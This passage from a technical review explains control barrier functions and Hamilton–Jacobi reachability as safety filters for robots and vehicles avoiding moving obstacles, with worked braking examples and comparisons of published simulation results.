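| Approach at a constant 5 m/s | d − (v + w)²/(2a) | 22.5 m |
| Approach at 5 m/s and accelerate at up to 2 m/s² | d − (v + w)²/(2(a − c)) | 37.5 m |

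All three functions are short, and each is correct for the obstacle it assumes. A barrier function therefore still requires a prediction. The designer makes it in advance by assuming a limit on the obstacle's speed or acceleration, and the guarantee fails if the obstacle exceeds that limit. Set-based prediction depends on the same kind of limit.

### Limits that apply to every method

On the straight track, no distance is enough if the obstacle can accelerate as hard as the robot, because the robot may never bring the closing speed down to zero. The robot's top speed matters too, because in the last row of the table it needs five seconds to match the obstacle's speed, and by then both are moving at 15 m/s, the robot in reverse. If the robot cannot reverse, an obstacle that keeps coming will eventually hit it. *Safety-Critical Control of Nonholonomic Vehicles in Dynamic Environments using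 Velocity Obstacles* (2023) designs barriers for vehicles among moving obstacles. In that paper, a safe speed relative to an obstacle exists only if the vehicle's top speed is at least as high as the obstacle's.

These limits are physical, so they also apply to filters based on reachable sets. Where they apply, the most any filter can guarantee is that the robot will be stationary when the obstacle arrives. Michael Hoy's doctoral thesis, *Methods for Collision-Free Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots in Unknown Cluttered Environments* (2014), calls this passive motion safety in its literature review and notes that in some situations nothing stronger can be proved. This guarantee is essentially the same as the not-at-fault guarantee of Vaskov and colleagues.

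*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) gives the distances that such guarantees require. To stop in time, the robot needs its own braking distance plus the distance the obstacle covers while the robot brakes, which is 10 + 10 = 20 metres in the example. A friendlier guarantee also leaves the obstacle enough room to stop. If the obstacle reacts instantly and brakes at 5 m/s², this adds 2.5 metres. The total of 22.5 metres is the same as for the robot that reverses, because bringing the closing speed to zero at 5 m/s² takes the same distance whether the robot reverses at the end or the obstacle brakes.

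The formulas in *Formal Verification* also account for a controller that acts only at intervals. If the robot checks its surroundings every 0.1 seconds and could be accelerating at 5 m/s² in between, it needs about 3 metres more room. The CBF condition assumes that the filter corrects the input continuously, so on a real computer the designer has to add a similar margin.

### Why the distance alone does not work

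As with the car and the wall, the plain distance fails as a barrier for any robot that controls its acceleration. The CBF condition covers only the first derivative of the distance, but the input appears only in the second. The distance is therefore said to have relative degree two. Sawarkar and colleagues reject distance-based barriers for car-like and two-wheeled robots for this reason.

If the robot can set its velocity directly, the relative degree is one and the distance to the obstacle can serve as the barrier function. The laser-scanner filter of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues calculates a safe velocity and depends on a lower-level controller to follow it, but a real robot takes time to change speed.

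One remedy is to subtract the braking distance, as in the example above. Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu object that such a barrier certifies safety only by braking, so it rejects states from which the vehicle could steer past the obstacle. In an open square, the robot in the example could probably avoid the obstacle with a slight turn at 20 metres. The braking barrier would already count that state as unsafe, so the objection that barrier functions are too cautious is justified here.

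The other remedy is a high-order CBF, which puts a condition on the second derivative. Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, use the form

h″ + (λ₁ + λ₂)h′ + λ₁λ₂h ≥ 0,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are positive numbers, called gains, that the designer chooses. The robot must also start in a state where both h and h′ + λ₁h are non-negative. In the example with an obstacle at constant speed, h is the distance d, and its second derivative is the robot's braking rate b. With both gains equal to 1 per second, the condition becomes b ≥ 2(v + w) − d.

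This avoids having to work out a braking distance, but it ignores the braking limit of 5 m/s². Suppose the agent keeps trying to drive at 10 m/s. The filter begins to brake when the gap is 30 metres and brakes only as hard as the condition requires. After 0.62 seconds, the required braking exceeds 5 m/s², so the quadratic program has no solution and the filter has no valid output. The gap is still 21 metres at that moment, and the robot needs only 17 to avoid the obstacle by braking fully and then reversing.

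Gains of 0.9 solve the problem here. The filter starts to brake at 33 metres, and the required braking peaks just below 5 m/s². But the same gains would fail if the closing speed were 16 m/s instead of 15. Lower gains would work at higher speeds too, but they make the filter intervene earlier at every speed. Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu note that high-order barriers are difficult to tune and that they certify only part of the original safe set.

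### Several obstacles at once

Each additional obstacle adds an inequality, and one input has to satisfy them all. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) calls the inequalities compatible at a state if such an input exists. If each inequality has the form cᵢ + dᵢ·u ≥ 0, they are compatible exactly when the weighted sum of the numbers cᵢ is non-negative for every choice of non-negative weights that makes the weighted sum of the vectors dᵢ zero.

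Suppose the robot on the track has one obstacle ahead and another catching up from behind. The barrier for the one ahead requires braking at 2 m/s² or more, while the barrier for the one behind allows at most 1 m/s². The robot could satisfy either barrier alone, but no braking rate satisfies both.

That test assumes unlimited inputs. With limited inputs, barriers can conflict even when they do not pull in opposite directions. Yang and He simulate a drone that can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² along each of two axes and must stay within 500 metres of two fixed points to keep radio contact. These distance limits produce the same kind of inequalities as obstacles do. The drone starts 450 metres from both points, flying away at about 20 m/s, and follows the command of an ordinary CBF filter for half a second. By then, it could satisfy either constraint alone with at least 0.15 m/s² to spare, but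 the best acceleration for both together falls short by 0.19 m/s².

This is because the two fixed points are on opposite sides of the drone's path. To satisfy one constraint alone, the drone can brake and also accelerate sideways towards that constraint's point. Accelerating sideways takes it away from the other point, so when both constraints apply it can only brake.

Yang and He also tested four drones that had to keep in radio contact and stay 10 metres apart while one of them flew to a ship. In the harder version of the task, the ordinary filter reached a point where it had no solution in all 20 runs. The drones' intended final positions met every distance limit, but their speed on the way to those positions caused a conflict. When the ship was 10 per cent closer, the filter completed all 20 runs.

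Their own controller calculates how much room the constraints together leave for choosing a command. At each step it predicts this room half a second ahead for nine possible commands and changes the command if too little would remain. It completed all the runs of both tasks, and in the harder one it first intervened one to two seconds before the ordinary filter failed. However, looking one step ahead does not guarantee that a command satisfying all the constraints will exist two steps ahead. Each drone also relies on a simple guess about how its neighbours will accelerate.

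*Safety-Critical Control of Nonholonomic Vehicles* has the same limitation. In its simulation, a vehicle avoids eight moving obstacles, but with several obstacles the guarantee holds only if the separate avoidance manoeuvres are compatible.

Sometimes a robot is boxed in and no method can find a new way out. A filter based on reachable sets still has its last verified plan, which it checked against all the obstacles together. When a quadratic program has no solution, there is no such plan to fall back on, so the designer has to add a backup.

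### How fast the safe set may shrink

In the example on the track, each new assumption about the obstacle required a new barrier function. Wiltz and Dimarogonas (2025), in *On Uniformly Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions*, compute one function and then adjust it over time. Their barriers have the form

B(x, t) = b(x) + λ(t).

The safe set at time t contains the states where b(x) ≥ −λ(t), so it grows when λ rises and shrinks when λ falls. The designer computes b once, taking the input constraints into account, and then only has to choose λ.

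Suppose a robot must stay out of a round danger zone whose radius can grow to 5 metres, and let b be the robot's distance from the centre minus 5 metres. If the zone's current radius is 3 metres, λ is 5 − 3 = 2 metres. The robot is then allowed as close as 3 metres from the centre, where b is −2 metres, but it must be able to back away if the zone grows.

An ordinary CBF need not ensure this, because its condition may hold only where b ≥ 0. Wiltz and Dimarogonas therefore require b to satisfy the condition wherever b ≥ −Λ, where Λ is the largest value that λ may take, and call such a function shiftable. Where b is negative, −α(b) is positive, so the robot must be able to make b rise at a rate of at least −α(b). With α(s) = s per second, a robot at b = −2 metres must be able to retreat at 2 m/s.

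An artificial system with two state variables, whose safe set is a disc, has a barrier that is not shiftable. Everywhere inside the disc and on its edge, the input is strong enough to stop the state drifting outwards. At some points just outside the edge, even the strongest input is too weak to stop the drift. A controller can therefore keep the system inside the disc, but it could not keep the system inside even a slightly larger safe set.

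For a shiftable b, the safe set may shrink no faster than the robot can retreat. If α is linear, or its graph for negative values curves in only one direction, the rule is

λ′(t) ≥ α(−λ(t)).

With α(s) = s per second, λ may fall at up to 2 m/s when it is 2 metres, but only at 1 m/s when it is 1 metre. The proof for this α uses the shiftability of b, which guarantees that the robot has an input for which b′ ≥ −b. Adding the rule λ′ ≥ −λ gives b′ + λ′ ≥ −(b + λ), which is the time-varying CBF condition for B. For nonlinear α, Wiltz and Dimarogonas had to prove new inequalities first.

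The choice of α affects how cautious the result is. With the linear α, the danger zone is allowed to grow from 3 to 4 metres in 0.7 seconds but never quite to reach 5, because the permitted rate of growth falls towards zero. A robot that can always retreat at 2 m/s could cope with faster growth. A square-root α lets λ reach zero in a finite time. In one of their examples, a simplified quadcopter, the best linear α found by computer allowed λ to fall seven times as fast as the one they derived by hand. Some of the caution that Kochdumper and colleagues criticise therefore comes from how the designer derives the function.

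In a simulation with a growing obstacle, a robot that could move in any direction went up to the obstacle and then backed away along its edge. Vehicles that could only drive forwards, or needed time to change speed, began to avoid it earlier. The barrier function b reflects how agile each vehicle is, even though the filter does not compute a future path.

The rule allows λ to jump upwards when an obstacle disappears, because a robot that was in the smaller safe set is also in the larger one. The theory excludes downward jumps, which could leave the robot outside the safe set with no time to react. The guarantee therefore fails when an obstacle appears abruptly, such as a cyclist whom the sensors detect late. Such an obstacle can also defeat a reachability filter unless the filter has allowed for hidden road users, for example by adding phantom obstacles. A designer could presumably add these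 to a barrier filter as well.

### From growing obstacles to moving ones

Changing λ changes the size of the safe set but not its position. *Decoupled Design of Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions via Equivariances* (Wiltz and Dimarogonas, 2025) extends the method to obstacles that travel. Most vehicles handle the same way everywhere, so a function computed for an obstacle in one place stays valid when the designer moves the function with the obstacle. The obstacle's speed must not exceed α(λ) divided by the most that b can change per metre (more precisely, the bound on how fast the robot can retreat replaces α here). In the danger-zone example, the limit is 2 m/s when λ is 2 metres. The zone's speed and growth rate together must stay within this limit, so a zone that travels at 1.5 m/s may grow by at most 0.5 m/s.

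In simulation, three car-like vehicles that could neither stop nor reverse faced oncoming obstacles. The rule allowed the obstacles to move almost as fast as the vehicles' top speed. The vehicles avoided them by steering, so a robot with enough space does not always need to be able to reverse. The filter estimated the obstacles' motion from their current and previous positions, without knowing their paths in advance.

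For obstacles that only travel, grow or shrink, the designer needs to know how fast they can do so, but not where they will go. This weakens the claim that moving obstacles make barrier functions impractical. However, the safety guarantee fails if an obstacle exceeds the maximum rate assumed in the design, even briefly.

For other kinds of change, Wiltz and Dimarogonas agree with Kochdumper and colleagues, writing that, to their knowledge, the general treatment of time-varying constraints with CBFs "remains an open problem". In principle, a designer could treat time as an additional state and compute a barrier for the enlarged system. However, the computation quickly becomes intractable, especially if the guarantee must hold indefinitely, and the designer would have to know the obstacle's entire motion in advance.

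Most existing methods for time-varying barriers also need an explicit model of the motion, or assume that control inputs can be very large or even unlimited. Sawarkar and colleagues, for example, assume that every obstacle moves either in a straight line at constant velocity or in a circle with a known centre and speed, which excludes a pedestrian who slows down at a kerb. They need this assumption because ∂h/∂t in their filter depends on the obstacle's acceleration, which the robot cannot measure directly.

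Wiltz and Dimarogonas note that such methods usually have to recompute the barrier when an obstacle departs even slightly from its assumed motion, which takes a lot of computing time. Their own method avoids this for the changes it covers, but they leave its extension to several time-varying constraints at once for future work. When the obstacle's motion changes, a reachability filter only has to update the region the obstacle could occupy, and can keep the robot's precomputed reachable sets.

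## Building a barrier function that works for moving obstacles

The braking barriers for the robot on the track do not account for steering around an obstacle. Some researchers therefore write the barrier in terms of the relative velocity between robot and obstacle. Others move a finished barrier along with the obstacle, or compute the largest safe set and use the result as the barrier.

### Keeping the relative velocity out of a cone

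Suppose a robot and an obstacle both keep their current velocities. Relative to the obstacle, the robot moves in a straight line, so the direction of its relative velocity determines whether they collide. Let ρ be the distance between their centres, r the sum of their radii, and φ the angle between the relative velocity and the line from the robot's centre to the obstacle's. If the robot is approaching, the smallest distance between the centres will be ρ sin φ, so they collide if φ is smaller than arcsin(r/ρ).

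The directions that lead to a collision form a cone with this half-angle. With r = 1 m, the half-angle is 30° at a distance of 2 m and 1.1° at 50 m. The collision-cone barrier is non-negative when the relative velocity lies outside the cone:

h = L√(s² + q²) − ρs, where L = √(ρ² − r²).

Here s is the closing speed, the part of the relative velocity that points at the obstacle, and q is the sideways part. L is the length of a tangent from the robot's centre to a disc of radius r around the obstacle. Both s and q depend on the robot's velocity, so braking and steering change h immediately. The barrier therefore has relative degree one and fits into an ordinary quadratic program.

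Its weakness is that the cone ignores how fast the robot is approaching. If the robot drifts straight towards an obstacle 50 m away at 0.1 m/s, they won't collide for 490 seconds, but h is already negative and the filter has to change the robot's motion immediately. On the straight track, this barrier would rule out every state in which the gap is shrinking, however large the gap is.

With many obstacles, the cones overlap and can together cover every relative velocity the robot can reach. *Beyond Collision Cones* (Park, Kim and Panagou, 2025) shows a robot surrounded by ten moving obstacles, where the cone filter has no solution even at the start, despite a large free area nearby.

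The velocity-obstacle barrier, as Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu describe it, uses the same cone but treats the region outside it as two overlapping half-planes. The relative velocity is safe if Lq ≥ rs or −Lq ≥ rs, which correspond to passing the obstacle on one side or the other. The filter has to enforce only one of these conditions and uses an on/off variable for each obstacle to choose which. This makes its optimization a mixed-integer program, like the one in the reachability filter of Kochdumper and colleagues, and it scales poorly as obstacles are added.

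### Allowing a slow approach

Park and colleagues replace the cone with a parabola whose shape depends on distance and speed:

h = −s + k₁Lq²/√(s² + q²) + k₂L.

The parabolic barrier allows the robot to head straight for an obstacle as long as its closing speed is at most k₂L, and to approach faster if part of its velocity points sideways. For obstacles with a radius of 0.7 m, k₂ is 0.505 per second, so the robot may close in at up to 25 m/s from 50 m away. If it drifts toward the obstacle at 0.1 m/s, it stays within the safe set until it is about 2 cm from contact. In the scene with ten surrounding obstacles, the robot was able to get out with this barrier and reached its goal after 7.9 seconds.

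Park and colleagues prove that the barrier is valid for a car-like robot with limited acceleration and steering. They assume a minimum speed and a minimum gap (0.2 m/s and 5 per cent of r in the simulations), and Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu objected to these assumptions.

Their own barrier, the shifted cone, subtracts an allowance from the closing speed before applying the cone test. A state is safe if

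L|q| ≥ r(s − κLᵖv²),

where v is the robot's own speed and the designer chooses κ and p. The sign of q determines on which side the robot is already passing, so the filter needs no on/off variable and solves an ordinary quadratic program. The proof requires neither a minimum speed nor a minimum gap.

The designer wants a large κ because a larger allowance makes the filter less cautious, but if κ is too large, the robot may have no input that satisfies the condition. Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu derive a formula for a value that is certain to work. For the vehicle in their simulations and p = 1, it gives about 0.014. They also use a slower numerical check that covers every state in a region instead of a sample of states. With it, they verified a value of 0.18, about thirteen times larger.

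The allowance grows with the square of the robot's speed because a faster car can change the direction of its velocity more quickly. As a result, the barrier can count a state as unsafe even when the robot is slow enough to stop almost immediately. Suppose a robot moving at 1 m/s is 50 m behind an obstacle moving at 0.9 m/s. It is closing at 0.1 m/s and has an allowance of 9 m/s, so the state is clearly safe. If the obstacle is instead stationary and the robot is moving at 0.1 m/s, the closing speed is the same but the allowance is only 0.09 m/s, so the barrier counts the state as unsafe.

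The vehicle model also leaves out tyre grip. At the simulated top speed of 3.5 m/s, full steering would produce a sideways acceleration of 17 m/s², more than an ordinary car's tyres can supply. A model of a real vehicle would probably need a tighter steering limit, which would reduce the allowance.

### How these barriers do in a crowd

Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu tested all four barriers on the same simulated scenes. A robot with a radius of 0.3 m had to drive 24 m through obstacles with a radius of 0.7 m, each moving in a random direction at up to 1.2 m/s. The table shows how often the robot reached the goal in 100 scenes for each number of obstacles.

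| Barrier | 20 obstacles | 50 obstacles | 100 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision cone | 22% | 6% | 0% |
| Velocity obstacle | 53% | 38% | 12% |
| Parabolic | 84% | 48% | 17% |
| Shifted cone (p = 1.2) | 92% | 67% | 27% |

The collision-cone and velocity-obstacle barriers have the same safe set, but their success rates differ greatly. A barrier function determines both where the robot may be and how quickly it may approach the edge of the safe set, and the second evidently had a large effect on success here.

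The paper gives only one total for runs that failed because of a collision, a quadratic program without a solution or the time limit, so we can't tell how often the robot hit something. Some of the densest scenes may also have had no safe route. If we enlarge each of the 100 obstacles by the robot's radius, their combined area is half that of the square they start in.

The shifted cone also changed the agent's commands least. With 20 obstacles, its average correction in successful runs, relative to the input limits, was 0.05, compared with 0.36 for the parabola and 0.47 for the cone. The averages cover different runs because the barriers succeeded in different scenes.

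Park and colleagues ran 300 simulations for each number of obstacles. With one obstacle, the collision cone and parabolic barriers succeeded in every run. Another barrier surrounds each obstacle with a circular zone that expands as the robot approaches. It had no solution in 1.7 per cent of the single-obstacle runs because it is not a valid CBF for a car-like robot. The parabolic barrier also succeeded in every run with ten obstacles, while the zone barrier almost never succeeded with more than 50.

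All four barriers in the table assume that obstacles keep a constant velocity. When a pedestrian turns, the relative velocity changes and can enter the cone without any action by the robot. The filter will then try to move it back out, but the safety proof no longer applies. Both sets of simulations used obstacles with constant velocity, so they did not test how well these barriers work when that assumption fails. The proofs for the parabola and the shifted cone also cover only one obstacle at a time.

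### Moving one barrier along with the obstacle

When Wiltz and Dimarogonas move a barrier along with an obstacle, they rely on the fact that a vehicle usually handles the same way everywhere, a symmetry that mathematicians call an equivariance. The moving barrier has the form

B(x, t) = b(D(x, p(t))) + λ(t).

The function b is a barrier for an obstacle at the origin, and p(t) is the obstacle's actual position. D subtracts p(t) from the robot's position and leaves the robot's heading unchanged. The offset λ(t) changes the size of the safe set.

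If the obstacle moves at speed |p′|, its motion can lower B at a rate of at most ℓ|p′|, where ℓ is the most that b can change per metre. Because b is shiftable, there is a rate g(λ) at which the robot is certain to be able to raise b at the edge of the safe set. B therefore remains a barrier as long as

ℓ|p′(t)| − λ′(t) ≤ g(λ(t)).

In one numerical example, a unicycle robot directly controls its forward speed and turning rate. It must drive at 1 to 2 m/s and can turn at up to 0.9 rad/s (assuming the paper's units are metres and seconds), so it cannot stop, and its tightest turn at top speed has a radius of 2.2 m. Obstacles with a radius of 2 m come towards it while swinging from side to side. Wiltz and Dimarogonas compute b numerically, once, and find that ℓ is about 1 and g is 1.99 m/s. The obstacles may therefore move at up to 1.99 m/s in any direction, and the robot avoids them.

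The proofs for the collision cone and its variants assume constant obstacle velocity, so they would not apply to these obstacles, which swing from side to side. In a second simulation, the obstacles' radius also varied between 1 and 3 m as they moved. Two car-like robots, one with a steering limit of 20° and the other with a limit of 45°, each needed a different b, but the same description of the obstacles' motion worked for both.

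The rule can be stricter than necessary. In another example, a robot that can move at 1 m/s in any direction has to stay inside a moving circle with a radius of 0.25 m. It could keep up with a circle moving at 1 m/s, but the rule allows only 0.76 m/s.

The dynamics of most ground vehicles are also symmetric under rotation, so the method can handle a long obstacle that turns. The far end of a turning lorry moves faster than its middle, so the speed limit has to cover the far end. If a lorry turns at 0.2 rad/s, a point 5 m from its pivot moves at 1 m/s. The symmetry can fail where the road surface changes. A car handles differently on a patch of ice, so a barrier computed for dry road is not valid there.

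### Computing the largest safe set

Wiltz and Dimarogonas still need a barrier b to start from. Hamilton–Jacobi (HJ) reachability can compute one systematically. It works backward in time to calculate a value for every state, and the sign of the value shows whether the robot can still avoid a collision from that state.

Let d(x, t) be the signed distance between robot and obstacle at time t, which is negative if they overlap. The value of a state is the smallest distance that will occur between now and a final time T, if the robot acts as well as possible and the disturbance w as badly as possible:

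V(x, t) = max over u, min over w, of the smallest d(x(τ), τ) for t ≤ τ ≤ T.

The disturbance can depend on what the robot is doing but not on what it will do later. The robot can guarantee that it will avoid the obstacle until T, whatever the disturbance does, if and only if V(x, t) is at least zero.

Derajić gives the equation that V satisfies, which holds for moving obstacles too:

min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V), d(x, t) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = d(x, T).

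The term H(x, ∇V) is the best rate at which the robot can make V change through its own motion when the disturbance is at its worst:

H(x, ∇V) = max over u, min over w, of ∇V·f(x, u, w).

The equation requires both expressions inside the braces to be non-negative and at least one of them to be zero. The second expression cannot be negative because the smallest distance from now on is never larger than the present distance. If the second expression is positive, the closest approach is still to come, so the first expression must be zero and the value stays constant when both sides act optimally.

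We can check by hand whether the barrier for the oncoming obstacle on the track is an HJ value function. The robot can brake at up to a = 5 m/s², and the obstacle can accelerate at up to c = 2 m/s². The barrier was d − s²/(2(a − c)), where d is the distance and s is the closing speed. When the robot brakes at b and the obstacle accelerates at e, the barrier changes at the rate −s + s(b − e)/(a − c). This rate is zero under the best braking, b = a, and the worst acceleration, e = c. The second expression in the equation, the distance minus the barrier, is s²/(2(a − c)), which is positive. The equation therefore holds, and the barrier is an HJ value function for a horizon long enough to include the closest approach. At a closing speed of 15 m/s, its value is 37.5 m less than the distance.

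In general, V works as a barrier function because ∂V/∂t + H is never negative. Wherever V is differentiable, the robot therefore has an input that keeps V from decreasing, whatever the disturbance does. The time-varying CBF condition is weaker inside the safe set, where it allows the barrier function to decrease at a limited rate.

This argument has two gaps. First, V can have kinks, where its slope does not exist, for example at states where dodging left and dodging right are equally good. Second, V covers only the time until T. For a fixed obstacle, V usually converges as the horizon grows, and the states where the limit is non-negative form the maximal safe set, but the limit may not exist if the obstacle keeps moving.

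A filter based on HJ reachability often doesn't intervene until V is nearly zero, then takes over with the best evasive action. Using V as a barrier gives a smoother correction. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Tonkens and Herbert, 2022) describes a version of V designed to serve as a barrier, the control barrier-value function introduced by Choi and colleagues. It multiplies each future distance by e^(γ(τ−t)) before taking the minimum. This factor is always positive, so it does not change which states are safe, but it builds in the rate γ at which the barrier may fall. The filter's quadratic program then has a solution as long as it uses the same γ or a larger one. Ordinary HJ reachability corresponds to γ = 0, so V itself can serve as the barrier with any positive rate.

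Tonkens and Herbert also use HJ reachability to repair hand-written barriers, which might be too cautious at low speed and unsafe at high speed. Their method starts the calculation from the existing barrier instead of from the distance, and they prove that each round of updates leaves the barrier at least as safe as before. Once the updates converge, the barrier is valid. A designer can also use the method when conditions change, for instance if the wind is stronger than the original barrier allowed for.

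### What the calculation costs

A computer solves the equation on a grid of states. It starts at time T, where V equals the distance, and moves backward in time in small steps. At each step, it calculates how much the best input and the worst disturbance would change the value at every grid point. If the new value is larger than the distance at that point, the computer replaces it with the distance.

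The size of the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points along each axis, a robot with four state variables needs 10⁸ grid cells, and one with six needs 10¹². At four bytes per cell, those grids take up 400 megabytes and 4 terabytes. Derajić puts the practical limit at five or six state variables, and even these need coarse grids. One five-variable problem in the dissertation used only seven points each for heading and speed.

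Each solution is also valid only for the unsafe set used to compute it. When an obstacle departs from its predicted path, d(x, t) changes and the computer has to compute a new solution, which takes seconds to minutes. Reusing an earlier solution helps if little has changed. Derajić mentions a method that updates the safe set as a robot discovers free space, but these updates still took a second on average.

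One workaround is to solve many scenes in advance and train a neural network to generalise from them. Derajić did this with 40,000 scenes for robots among moving obstacles. Computing the solutions took about 20 hours and training took another 15. The number of possible scenes also increases very quickly with the number of obstacles, so even a training set this large includes only a small fraction of the possible crowded scenes.

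### One calculation for every pedestrian

Derajić instead describes the robot and one obstacle together, using their relative position and motion. In these coordinates, the unsafe set, where the two collide, is a fixed disc around the origin, so one calculation is enough for every obstacle of the same kind. The calculation treats the obstacle's steering or acceleration as the disturbance w, which may take any value within its limits.

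Four numbers describe the state of a delivery robot and a pedestrian: the pedestrian's position relative to the robot (two coordinates), the angle between their headings, and the pedestrian's speed. The robot moves at 0.25 to 1 m/s, so it cannot stop, and turns at up to 0.8 rad/s. The pedestrian walks at a constant speed of up to 1.2 m/s and turns at up to 0.35 rad/s. Their centres must stay at least 0.8 m apart. A graphics card computes the solution on a grid of 1.28 million points in about ten seconds.

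If the pedestrian is walking straight towards the robot at 1.2 m/s, a collision may become unavoidable while the pedestrian is still several metres in front of the robot. A barrier based on distance alone would mark only the 0.8 m disc as unsafe.

The assumed turning rate of 0.35 rad/s is rather low for a pedestrian. A quarter turn at that rate takes 4.5 seconds, and a person can easily turn faster. Derajić chose limits meant to cover most of the movement in recorded walking paths. A higher limit would cover more people but also enlarge the unsafe region.

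### Learning only the correction

The filter could look up V in the finished grid, but a small neural network takes less memory and gives smooth slopes. Derajić does not train the network to predict V directly. The barrier is instead

h(z) = d(z) − R(z), with R(z) ≥ 0,

where z is the relative state and R is the network's output. A formula supplies the exact distance d, and the network learns only how much to subtract because of the robot's limited ability to brake and turn. In the example on the track, R would be the 37.5 m. The network has 4,837 parameters and takes five and a half minutes to train. Together with the grid calculation, this is several hundred times faster than the 35 hours for whole scenes.

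The last layer of the network outputs only positive numbers, so h is never larger than the distance. Even if the network is poorly trained, the barrier cannot mark a state as safe when the robot and the obstacle already overlap.

The plain distance has the same property, so this guarantee does not prevent the barrier from classifying a state as safe when a collision is unavoidable. For example, the car approaching a wall at 20 m/s needs 25 m to stop, so at 20 m from the wall the true value is 20 − 25 = −5 m. If a network underestimated the correction as 18 m, h would be +2 m and the state would appear safe. Derajić acknowledges that the guarantee works in only one direction, and relies on experiments to show that the learned function is accurate enough to work as a CBF.

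When the filter runs, it uses the pedestrian's observed motion, not the worst possible motion, to calculate how fast the barrier is changing. The exact V, computed for the worst case, already ensures that the robot has a suitable input for every motion within the limits, so the filter only has to respond to the current one. Requiring safety against the worst motion again would make the filter needlessly cautious. In practice, though, the filter estimates the pedestrian's motion from successive observations, which are noisy and slightly late.

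### Combining several obstacles

With m pedestrians nearby, the filter evaluates the same network m times and combines the results into one barrier:

h = −(1/β) ln(e^(−βh₁) + … + e^(−βhₘ)).

This is a smooth version of the minimum. The pedestrian with the smallest margin has the most influence, and that influence shifts gradually if another pedestrian becomes more dangerous. The filter of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues uses a similar formula to combine its laser-scanner points.

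The combined value is never larger than the smallest individual margin, so the smoothed filter is at least as cautious as one that checks that every margin is non-negative. The combined value can be lower than the smallest margin by up to ln(m)/β. Derajić uses β = 4. With distances in metres, two pedestrians with margins of 0.5 m each then give a combined value of 0.33 m. With 15 pedestrians at equal margins, the combined value is 0.68 m below that margin, which is a lot for a robot in a crowd.

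A newly detected pedestrian also lowers the combined value immediately, even from far away. If the value is 0.1 m, it stays non-negative only if the new pedestrian's own margin is at least 0.28 m. If the value is zero, any new pedestrian makes it negative. The filter therefore has to recheck the barrier whenever a pedestrian comes into view, and the designer has to provide a fallback in case the check fails.

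Combining the barriers also does not resolve conflicts between them. Every pairwise barrier and the combination can be positive even when there is no safe way out. In principle, the method based on whole scenes does not have this flaw.

### Tests with moving obstacles

Derajić first tested the combined barrier in simulated crowds whose pedestrians made no attempt to avoid the robot. The filter received the positions and speeds of everyone within 3.3 m. Over 100 scenes for each crowd size, the delivery robot crossed without a collision in about 95 per cent of scenes with five pedestrians, 92 per cent with ten and 82 per cent with 15. The best of four planning methods succeeded in 64 per cent of scenes with 15 pedestrians. Routes and travel times were similar with all the methods, so the filter's higher success rate did not come from long detours.

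One of those four methods, the planner trained on 40,000 whole scenes, performed worse than the pairwise barrier even though it can in principle account for conflicts between pedestrians. Its training data may have included too few crowded scenes, but the planner also updated its commands only 20 times a second, compared with 250 for the filter. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

A simulated quadrotor gives a more direct comparison between barriers, because all three filters corrected the same simple controller.

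| Barrier | Success with 5 pedestrians | Success with 20 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from HJ reachability | 100% | 91% |
| High-order CBF on the distance | 95% | 79% |
| Collision cone | 98% | 76% |

With 20 obstacles, the collision cone succeeded in 76 per cent of the quadrotor runs here but in only 22 per cent of Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu's runs. The quadrotor can accelerate in any direction, unlike a car, and its filter ignored pedestrians more than 3.3 m away, so distant cones did not restrict it. A barrier's success rate evidently depends heavily on the vehicle and the test, so rates from different papers are not comparable.

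Derajić suggests three causes for the failures in dense crowds. Several pedestrians together may have blocked every escape route, some turned faster than the assumed limit, and some came into view too late. The experiments don't show how much each contributed.

The hardware tests are demonstrations and don't provide statistics. A delivery robot avoided pedestrians using its onboard sensors and computer. In the run that Derajić plots, the barrier value briefly dropped below zero, and only the extra distance built into the 0.8 m prevented contact. In another test, a tiny quadrotor flying among five others completed its task with the learned barrier but crashed into another quadrotor with each of the two alternatives in the table. This test covered only one scenario.

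Derajić's filter also differs from the theory in that it may violate the safety condition, subject to a penalty, so that the quadratic program always has a solution. The penalty is high, but a small violation generally remains whenever the condition affects the robot's command. Strictly speaking, the proof therefore generally does not apply when the filter is needed.

### Robots with more state variables

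A grid with four variables is enough for a wheeled robot and a pedestrian, but not for a drone whose tilt and rotation matter. Training a network directly on the HJ equation avoids the grid. With an unlimited horizon, however, any constant lower than every possible distance also solves the equation, because its slope is zero everywhere. Training can easily settle on such a constant, which gives no information about safety.

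Derajić prevents this by also giving the network examples of correct values. When the robot's equations are linear in the input and the input limits form a box, the best input at each instant is at a corner of the box, such as full braking with full left steering. A computer can therefore search sequences of these extreme inputs and record how well the best sequence avoids a collision. On a pendulum, this search stayed within the limits from almost every state that a grid calculation had shown to be safe, whereas sampling from all possible inputs often failed. Derajić also used the method for systems with up to 13 state variables and for a robot and a pedestrian. The search covers only a limited time and number of sequences, so its values contain errors that the network may learn.

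### The same safe set, computed at different times

No valid barrier can certify states outside the maximal safe set, and for a stationary unsafe set the HJ value function describes exactly that set. A filter based on forward reachable sets can use the same set by requiring every plan to end in it. For moving obstacles, the counterpart is the invariably safe set that Wang and Althoff approximate at the end of their plans. Obstacle motion does not prevent a barrier function from describing such a set, so a barrier filter and a reachable-set filter can protect the same states if they make the same assumptions about the robot and the obstacles.

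Building a barrier requires finding a safe response in advance for every relative state and every motion the obstacle is allowed to make, whereas a forward reachability filter checks only the current candidate plans. If a pedestrian turns faster than 0.35 rad/s, Derajić's barrier needs a new grid calculation and a newly trained network, while a reachability filter can enlarge that pedestrian's predicted region in the next planning cycle.

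## Training the agent with the filter in place

Reachability filters and barrier filters both work with any agent, so a designer can add one after training the agent. The designer can also leave the filter on throughout training, or use it only to teach the agent.

| Use of the filter | Actions carried out in training | Filter at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment only | The agent's own | Yes |
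| Training and deployment | Filtered | Yes |
| Training only | Filtered | No |
| Guide for learning | The agent's own | No |

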